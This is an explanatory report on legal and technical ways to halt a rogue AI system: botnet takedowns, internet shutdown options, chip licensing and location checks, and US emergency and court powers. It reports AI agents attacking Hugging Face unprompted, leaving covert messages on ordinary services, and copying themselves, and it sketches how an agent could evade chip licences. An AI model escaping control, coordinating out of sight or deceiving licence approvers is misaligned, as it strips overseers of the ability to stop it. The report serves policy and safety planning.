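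Lawyers also disagree about whether the 1934 act covers the internet. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, points out that supporters of net neutrality, who want to stop internet providers from favouring some traffic, may have strengthened the case that it does by arguing that the Federal Communications Commission could regulate internet providers under the same act. In January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the commission's latest attempt to do so, which weakens the argument that internet providers are "carriers" subject to wartime priority orders. The ruling matters less for the power to close facilities, because that part of the section does not mention carriers.

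The executive branch has kept the option of using section 706. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that at least one of the emergency documents under review in the George W. Bush administration was meant to put that section into effect.

Some members of Congress have tried to restrict or remove the power. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* describes a 2020 bill that would have allowed a shutdown only in response to an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. The president would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours of acting. Eshoo's office also proposed compensating providers and their customers for any shutdown. Another proposal, from a group that included Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden, would have removed the power altogether, according to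 NetChoice's *Rand Paul, Tulsi Gabbard, Thomas Massie, Ron Wyden Join Forces*. The limits in Eshoo's bill would not have prevented a narrow order against a rogue agent, but they would have made it harder to disconnect a whole region when nobody knew which building the agent was in.

### How courts have stopped botnets

Courts have more experience than presidents in disconnecting dangerous software such as botnets, which are large groups of hijacked computers that take orders from a criminal's servers. As with an AI system that has spread, investigators can't visit every machine, so they try to cut the connections between them.

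In February 2010, Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia for an order against Waledac, a botnet that sent huge amounts of spam. The judge granted it the same day, without notifying the botnet's operators, who could otherwise have moved the botnet first. The order required Verisign, the American company that runs the .com registry, to disable 277 domain names. Within three days, Microsoft reported that most of the infected computers had lost contact with the operators. The company and outside researchers also had to disrupt a second channel, through which the infected computers passed orders directly to one another.

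In April 2011, the Justice Department went further against Coreflood, malware that stole banking details. It sued the unknown operators in a Connecticut court under laws that let the government seek injunctions against continuing fraud and illegal wiretapping. Agents seized five control servers and took over 29 domain names. The court also let the government run a replacement server, which sent a stop command to the malware when infected computers in the United States contacted it for orders. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Contacts from infected US machines fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 in nine days.

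These cases show that a court can act within a day at the request of a private company or the government, and that an order to one registry can affect machines worldwide. But the preparation took much longer. Microsoft and its partners had studied Waledac for months, and Coreflood had operated for nearly a decade.

Both botnets also depended on orders from outside. An agent that relies on a commercial model has a similar weakness, but one that runs an open-weight model on the machine it has taken over does not. Disabling that agent's domains might stop its copies from coordinating, but each copy would still work. Coreflood's malware also had a built-in stop command, which an AI agent might lack.

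### What volunteers achieved against Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day it generated a new list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. Defenders had to block every name on the list, because the worm's authors needed to register only one to send it instructions. Security companies, researchers and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group, worked out how the worm generated its lists, and registered or blocked the names in advance.

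In March 2009 the botnet's authors released a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 country domains. Within a few weeks, the group persuaded registries around the world to cooperate without a court order or treaty, and largely kept the authors from using the domains to control the botnet. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and in April the authors used this channel to install other malware, including Waledac, on some of them.

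The group could not clean the infected computers, because they belonged to millions of people who had not asked for help. In its own review, the group called this its biggest failure, and many of the computers stayed infected for years.

Cooperation on this scale would help against a rogue AI, but blocking domain names in advance might not. The volunteers could predict Conficker's domains because a fixed formula produced them. An AI agent can choose where to communicate as it goes along, and it may choose a legitimate service. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages in a shared software store and files on an outside service, and no one would have put either on a list of suspicious domains.

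### Cutting off a system that has spread worldwide

In November 2025, Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined three last resorts against a rogue AI: shutting down the global internet, using nuclear explosions to damage electronics, and releasing specialised AI to combat the rogue system. He chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice. He assumed that the rogue AI was an imminent threat to humanity or the US government and could survive without people to maintain its hardware.

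#### Shutting down the internet

One way to shut down the internet is through routing. Networks use the border gateway protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also detect the withdrawal and automatically reverse it.

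The domain name system looks like an easier target, but a capable AI could stay connected without it by saving the numerical addresses it needed, since domain names exist for human convenience. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers were shut down, lookups would fail gradually because other computers keep copies of the records. Most lookups would fail after about a day.

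Physical disconnection would be harder to evade but much harder to carry out. There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, domestic lines and private fiber would still carry some of the rest, so the AI's communications would probably slow but not stop.

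Any of these measures would badly disrupt finance, public safety and industry. None would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise the deletion without the internet.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce this tenfold, to 50 volts. Large data centers may therefore be fairly well protected, but power lines collect far more of the energy and are not protected.

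Each explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Vermeer lists four conditions for such an attack to make sense. The pulse would have to damage enough equipment, which nobody can confirm without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would be met. If responders knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead.

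#### AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of counter-AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing capacity. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into computers and remain on them, so a government using either would be releasing software much like the rogue AI it was trying to stop.

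The hunter would have one clear advantage because its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are still speculative. He concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and on planning for one with other countries in advance.

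#### What the analysis leaves out

The paper excludes local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data center, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. It also excludes microwave weapons and physical attacks on power stations and computing sites, because they would be difficult to use worldwide. It does not examine which laws would allow any of the three options.

Its pessimistic conclusion applies to an extremely capable AI system. A weaker system might depend on the same domains, software and download sites as everyone else. Blocking downloads from Hugging Face, for example, would have interrupted some of the copying in Palisade Research's experiments while leaving the rest of the internet running.

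## Could AI chips be built to stop without permission to run?

Cutting power or network access works only if someone can reach the right building or cable. Engineers have proposed AI chips that need a renewable digital permit, called an operating licence, and stop when it runs out. Officials could stop such a chip by withholding its next licence, even if they didn't know where the chip was. These chips are still a proposal. The related technology already in use is software that reports a chip's location but cannot stop it.

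### How an operating licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one design in detail. A small circuit called a security block controls something the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Whoever grants permission, perhaps the manufacturer or a regulator, holds a secret digital key for signing licences. The manufacturer wires a matching public key into the block, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The cycle then runs as follows:

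1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, so it cannot compute.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the licence and adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the function it controls until a new licence arrives.

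The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The owner could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

Unlike an ordinary chip, a licensed chip stops unless someone authorises it to continue. Petrie chose this default because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The default also puts the burden on the operator, who has to keep asking for permission.

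A chip that is refused a licence need not stop working entirely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) suggests that an unlicensed chip could still perform a basic set of safe actions, or that only very large training runs would need a licence. But a simple licence covers the whole chip, whatever program it is running. A regulator who doesn't know which chips a rogue agent is using would have to refuse licences for many, which would stop other people's work on all of them.

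### How long a refusal takes

A chip keeps running until its current licence ends. If the regulator decides at a random point in the licence period, the average wait for the chip to stop is half the period. The table's last column assumes that chips renew only at expiry and that their expiry times are evenly spread.

| Licence length | Longest wait | Average wait | Chips stopped by a 12-hour failure of the licensing service |
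|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1.7% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |

Shorter licences allow a faster deliberate cutoff but also increase the damage from an accidental one. Suppose the licensing service fails for three days and a million chips depend on it, each renting for $2 an hour. With 24-hour licences, every chip stops within a day, and the lost computing is worth about $120 million. With 30-day licences, a tenth of the chips stop during the outage, and the loss is about $7 million. Neither figure includes the harm to hospitals or banks that rely on the chips, and someone who wanted to cause that harm could attack the licensing service.

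If chips renewed early, with half of a 24-hour licence left, they could all survive a 12-hour failure, but a refusal to renew would then take 18 hours on average to stop a chip. Petrie mostly assumes daily renewal, but also suggests making licences last for days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection.

An AI agent that can copy itself could spread before even a 24-hour licence expires, since a fast connection could carry dozens of copies of a large model in 12 hours. But the copies need chips to run on, and if those chips also need licences, a regulator can eventually stop them all. Licensing could therefore stop copies that responders can't find, while responders use faster methods on the copies they can find.

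An agent could also stretch an allowance that counts operations, making one day's allowance last ten days by running the chip at a tenth of its normal speed. An expiry date avoids this but requires a clock on the chip that the owner can't alter. In Petrie's design, a brief power cut would reset the allowance to zero, and the chip couldn't resume work without a new licence. Responders might welcome this, but operators would have to wait for a new licence after every ordinary power failure.

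### Designs and their readiness

The term "operating license" comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (April 2024) proposed adding the lock through an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. He thought existing chips might support it within a year if they had certain common security features. Because a firmware lock may have a single weak point, his 2025 design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

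Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie and colleagues had proposed by 2024, would go further by using a secure processor to monitor what an AI chip was computing and enforce rules about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an enclosure that could permanently disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

*Resourced Authority* (August 2026) proposed a licence with both a computing budget and an expiry date. People would set the budget online from time to time, and the chip would enforce it offline each time it ran the model. A limit built into the hardware would apply even if someone issued a licence that was too generous. This design has not been built either.

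In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated the readiness of hardware-enabled restrictions as low, meaning they lacked even working prototypes. It gave its highest rating to controls installed in the data center, including kill switches for chips. A government that can already send inspectors into a building therefore has less need for licensed chips, which would be most useful in places it can't inspect.

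### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is much closer to widespread use. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

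*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method reveals little about chips that are still in transit or in a warehouse, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also have another machine, closer to the server, answer in the chip's place. To prevent this, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its physical quirks. Their 2026 prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

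Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional tool in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a 150-megawatt data center could hold. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

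Knowing a chip's location would tell responders which building to go to, but someone would still have to stop the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that deactivate or limit themselves when they leave an authorised area. It presents this as a way to reduce smuggling and does not claim that it would be perfectly secure.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China in breach of export controls. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, first wanted a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The act he later cosponsored is much milder.

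The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff at the Commerce Department.

In June, one of the bill's House sponsors proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden destination. Inspections, company attestations or location signals could qualify. But the amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, automatic shutdown outside a permitted area, or physical changes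 to chips for location checks. It also exempts chips inside the United States, where most frontier models run.

On December 3, 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill. The act had changed little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill. If the act becomes law in this form, it will help officials find diverted chips but won't let them turn the chips off. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

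### What chipmakers say

Nvidia's position on location tracking has changed. In 2025 the company told congressional staff that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, former staffers told Semafor, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

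Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account, recalling that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Its decision to make some customers use Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible.

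That decision doesn't show that Nvidia would accept an off switch. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers". This objection is harder to dismiss for a licence check than for a location check, because only a failed licence check can stop the chip.

### Tampering and chips already sold

A chip's owner can try to remove the lock in a laboratory. In Petrie's design, the attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of security blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Many circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the most advanced chips. An attacker might instead find a flaw in the cryptography, so Petrie recommends using several kinds of block on each chip.

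His main aim is to stop a secret, well-funded project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That makes sense for preventing large-scale training, but running one copy of a large model takes only about 13 chips. A criminal group might find it worthwhile to unlock that many, even if each chip was expensive to unlock.

A rogue agent can't physically alter the chip it runs on, and the security blocks accept only licences with a valid signature. The agent would probably have more success stealing a signing key or deceiving the people who approve licences.

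Chips already in use leave a bigger gap. A firmware update could add a lock to some of them, but their owners would have to install it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that one version of the flexible guarantees could be ready in under two years and retrofitted to existing chips. Unless existing chips were updated or retrofitted, regulators would have to wait for new chips to replace them.

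The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling every 10 months, according to research that Petrie cites. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide at most a quarter of the total after 20 months and an eighth after 30. This would greatly limit what anyone could train without permission. It would do much less to stop a rogue agent, which could run on a small number of old chips. The Chip Security Act's definition also excludes chips not made for data centers, and a top consumer graphics card can already run some models capable of copying themselves.

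### Who would hold the keys?

Someone who stole the signing key could defeat the system by issuing unlimited licences. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, all chips that depended on it would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but increases the risk that one missing party will hold up renewals.

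The rightful holder of the keys could also misuse them, for example to shut down a competitor or a political opponent's business. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that rules applied equally to everyone make it harder to single out one company. An official who can grant or refuse licences case by case could do so more easily. In June 2026 the US government needed Anthropic's cooperation to withdraw two models, but a government that controlled chip licences could have stopped the company's computing on its own. Leaving the keys with the manufacturer would keep this power from the government but give a private company similar power over its customers.

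Foreign buyers have particular reason to worry about a switch controlled from another country. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Buyers who distrust American chips may choose chips from elsewhere that have no lock. Independent experts could take apart a sample of chips to check for hidden functions, but *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes that neutral bodies verify chips.

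Countries could also share control of the licences, perhaps as part of a treaty. If a licence from any one of several governments were enough, no government could shut off another's chips, but any of them could keep a dangerous system running. If every government had to approve, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by withholding approval.

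## What can US officials and courts order under existing law?

No federal law lets officials shut down an AI system for being dangerous, and chips that stop working without a licence don't exist yet. To stop a system today, officials must therefore order a company to do it under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A court can also order a shutdown if someone brings a valid claim.

| Power | Who acts | What they must show | Who has to obey | Speed | Does it reach a US company serving US users? |
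|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | For the rule cited in June 2026, a risk of use by certain foreign military-intelligence services | The company that gets the notice | Hours | Only through its foreign users and staff |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President, usually through the Treasury | A national emergency arising largely abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Same day, once the president declares the emergency | Only where a foreigner has an interest |
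| Defense Production Act | President or a department | A national defence need, usually with a shortage | The company that gets the order | Days | Yes, but for the sake of supply |
| Computer-crime seizure | Prosecutors, with a judge's approval | Probable cause to believe someone committed a crime | Whoever holds the machines or data | Same day | Yes |
| Temporary restraining order | A judge, at a plaintiff's request | Immediate, irreparable harm and a credible legal claim | The defendants and anyone knowingly helping them | Same day | Yes |

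### A private letter from the Commerce Department

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. The department's regulations also cover releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". To act quickly, the department can privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. The department has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But the breadth of the June 2026 order against Anthropic was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

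The government did not publish the letter, but a copy has been public since June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two legal provisions he named, neither of which fits the order well.

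One is a regulation against supplying foreign military-intelligence services, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can notify a company that it needs a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few heavily sanctioned countries. Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner, including Anthropic's own engineers from allied countries, and he did not explain in it which military-intelligence use he feared. A licence application was unlikely to succeed, because the bureau presumes it will refuse.

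The other provision, a statute on emerging technologies, lets the commerce secretary impose an interim control on such a technology by informing a company that it needs a licence. But several agencies must first have identified the technology as essential to national security, through a process that includes public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global reports. That position is reasonable if the order depends on the military-intelligence rule, but harder to defend if it depends on the emerging-technology statute, unless the agencies had already identified models like these.

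### Does using a model count as an export?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might try to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to it.

The law most clearly covers the weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that such controls could exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

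The regulations could plausibly cover a model's outputs too. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. Code that shows an attacker how to exploit a vulnerability might therefore qualify as technology. However, Lutnick named only the models in his letter, not their outputs, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

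US authority over access is the most doubtful of the three. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The Commerce Department could reply that access gives away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The essay argues that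 the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export either. The comparison is good but doesn't settle the matter, because the regulations expressly exempt finished programs and have no such exemption for access to a model.

### The best case for the June order

A government lawyer could still defend the order. Congress allowed interim controls by letter, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. The lawyer could argue that after one bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, nobody could predict which prompts would work next, so blocking all foreign access was the surest way to keep attack code from foreign adversaries. The lawyer could add that the government tried a milder step first. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused.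 Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a similar account from an unnamed official.

On this view, American users lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that the government probably wanted a safety measure and that it focused on foreigners because it was using the only legal tool immediately available.

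This defence is reasonably convincing for keeping the weights from foreign intelligence services, but less so for an order covering every foreigner in the world. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, which is hard to explain if that ability was the concern. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, so some people suspected retaliation.

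Rozenshtein's larger argument is that, whether or not the order was lawful, Congress must set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. The government had shown that it could remove a frontier model from the market within hours, but no rule set out how dangerous a model must be to justify removal, who should verify the evidence or what a company must do to get the order lifted.

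The power is also poorly suited to stopping a rogue agent, because it restricts who may receive a technology but doesn't require anyone to stop running it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. A developer under the same order could also continue an internal test like OpenAI's in July, provided that no foreign staff had access. If companies start checking nationality, a future order of this kind will be more precise and therefore less useful for shutting a system down.

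### Why no court ruled on the order

Export-control orders are difficult to challenge because the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge arbitrary actions by federal agencies. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, but those claims are harder to win.

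Anthropic negotiated and did not sue. One of its customers, the US legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which its platform depended on, and that the order exceeded the export-control statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

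This can happen whenever the government withdraws a restriction before a court rules on it. While an appeal was pending in an earlier case, the State Department ended its policy of refusing one applicant's export licences. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. An order that lasts 19 days is likely to end before any court can decide whether it was legal, so the government can use the same power again while its legality remains in doubt. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

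### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This power is the basis for most US financial sanctions.

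The act could help against foreign misuse. If a Russian criminal group were running an agent on rented American servers, the Treasury could put the group on its sanctions list, and the cloud company would have to stop serving it. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The act is much less useful if an American company loses control of its own agent, because the threat comes from inside the country and the property may have no foreign owner.

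The act also exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films, from the president's control. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exemption to block a ban on new downloads of TikTok. Legion argued that a model's answers are informational materials too. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export regulations have no such limit. But the emerging-technology statute that Lutnick cited bars controls on any technology covered by the same exemption, so the argument might also have worked against his order.

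### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the military during the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies fill defence orders before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

This power applies to a US company with only US customers. Commerce Department rules on allocation mention orders that prohibit the use of a facility or divert it to another purpose. An official could therefore try to order a data center to give all its computing capacity to a defense agency, which would displace whatever had been running there. The act also protects companies from liability for obeying an order, so a cloud company would have less reason to delay.

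An order to shut down a dangerous AI agent fits poorly with the Defense Production Act's allocation power, which is for cases in which defense needs exceed the available supply. Before controlling distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential. A dangerous agent doesn't create a shortage of computers, so a court might see the order as an attempt to use a supply law for safety purposes. The government also can't requisition the data center under the act, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

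Most of the remaining powers expire on September 30, 2026, although the liability protection is permanent, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill described in Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the date by five years. Congress has let these powers lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, so an emergency plan that depends on the act could fail if Congress misses the deadline.

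### Seizing machines under computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers. If investigators have probable cause to believe that someone has done so, a judge can issue a warrant, by telephone if necessary, to search for and seize the machines or data involved, even if the machines' owner is innocent. Agents could then enter a data center, disconnect a server and take it away, which would stop the program running on it.

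Forfeiture lets the government keep property used in a crime. Innocent owners have a defence, and the process takes months or years, so forfeiture would not stop a running AI system but would prevent someone from restarting one that had already been seized.

A warrant is easiest to get when a person is directing the agent. If nobody intended the break-in, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone committed a crime, because the law applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no employee had told them to. A judge might still accept that investigators need the servers to find out whether anyone was responsible, but that is less certain than in an ordinary hacking case.

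Seizing one server also does not affect copies elsewhere, and federal agents may need the developer's help to find them. The All Writs Act of 1789 allows a judge to order a third party to give reasonable assistance in carrying out a warrant. Courts have not settled how much assistance a judge can require, partly because when Apple fought a 2016 order to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, the government withdrew its request before they resolved the question.

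### What the newer AI rules leave out

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before the action against Anthropic. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to that section, so it did not forbid Lutnick's use of export controls, but it gave him no authority either. As Perez notes, the order doesn't identify anyone who may halt a model. Its one firm instruction directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

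A voluntary system can delay a release if the developer cooperates. In June 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although no law required it to. The company had signed a model-testing agreement with the government in 2024. It may have complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The White House Accord of September 2026 does not address halting a model.

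State laws on frontier AI require developers to report safety incidents but don't give officials the power to order a model stopped. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. The states can seek fines from a developer that fails to report. But an official who receives a report that a model has escaped would have to persuade the company to stop it, call federal authorities or go to court.

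### How fast a court could act

Suppose an AI agent running on leased machines has broken into a hospital's network and is locking patient records. The hospital could sue the firm that runs the agent for negligence or interference with its computers. It could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims seek an injunction, though that claim also raises the problem of intent. A state attorney general could sue on the public's behalf. If the hospital didn't know who ran the agent, it could sue unnamed defendants, as Microsoft did over the Waledac botnet.

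The hospital would first ask for a temporary restraining order. Under the federal rules, a judge can issue one without hearing from the other side if sworn evidence clearly shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. Courts have judges on call outside working hours, so the hospital can get an order the same day. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time. To keep the agent stopped for longer, the hospital would need a preliminary injunction, which a judge grants after a hearing. The hospital would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship was in its favour, and that the injunction served the public interest.

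The judge would usually require the hospital to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. The bond could be very large for a popular model. Federal agencies don't have to post one.

An order binds the defendants, their staff and anyone who knowingly helps them after receiving notice. A cloud or colocation company that only keeps the machines running may deny that it is helping, so the hospital's lawyers would do better to name it as a defendant from the start. Anyone who disobeys risks fines or jail for contempt. But a court depends on people to carry out its orders, and an agent that can send out its weights in minutes could do so before the hospital's lawyers had drafted their request.

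Courts are therefore better suited to stopping harm that continues for days at a known location than to stopping an AI system before it is copied elsewhere. They are also more likely to act quickly on a narrow request. A judge can understand and reverse an order to disconnect one tenant's machines, whereas stopping a company's entire research programme raises questions of policy and evidence that take far longer to resolve.

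### The suit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* says the suit would leave existing products running. The case therefore doesn't test whether a court would shut off a dangerous system already in use.

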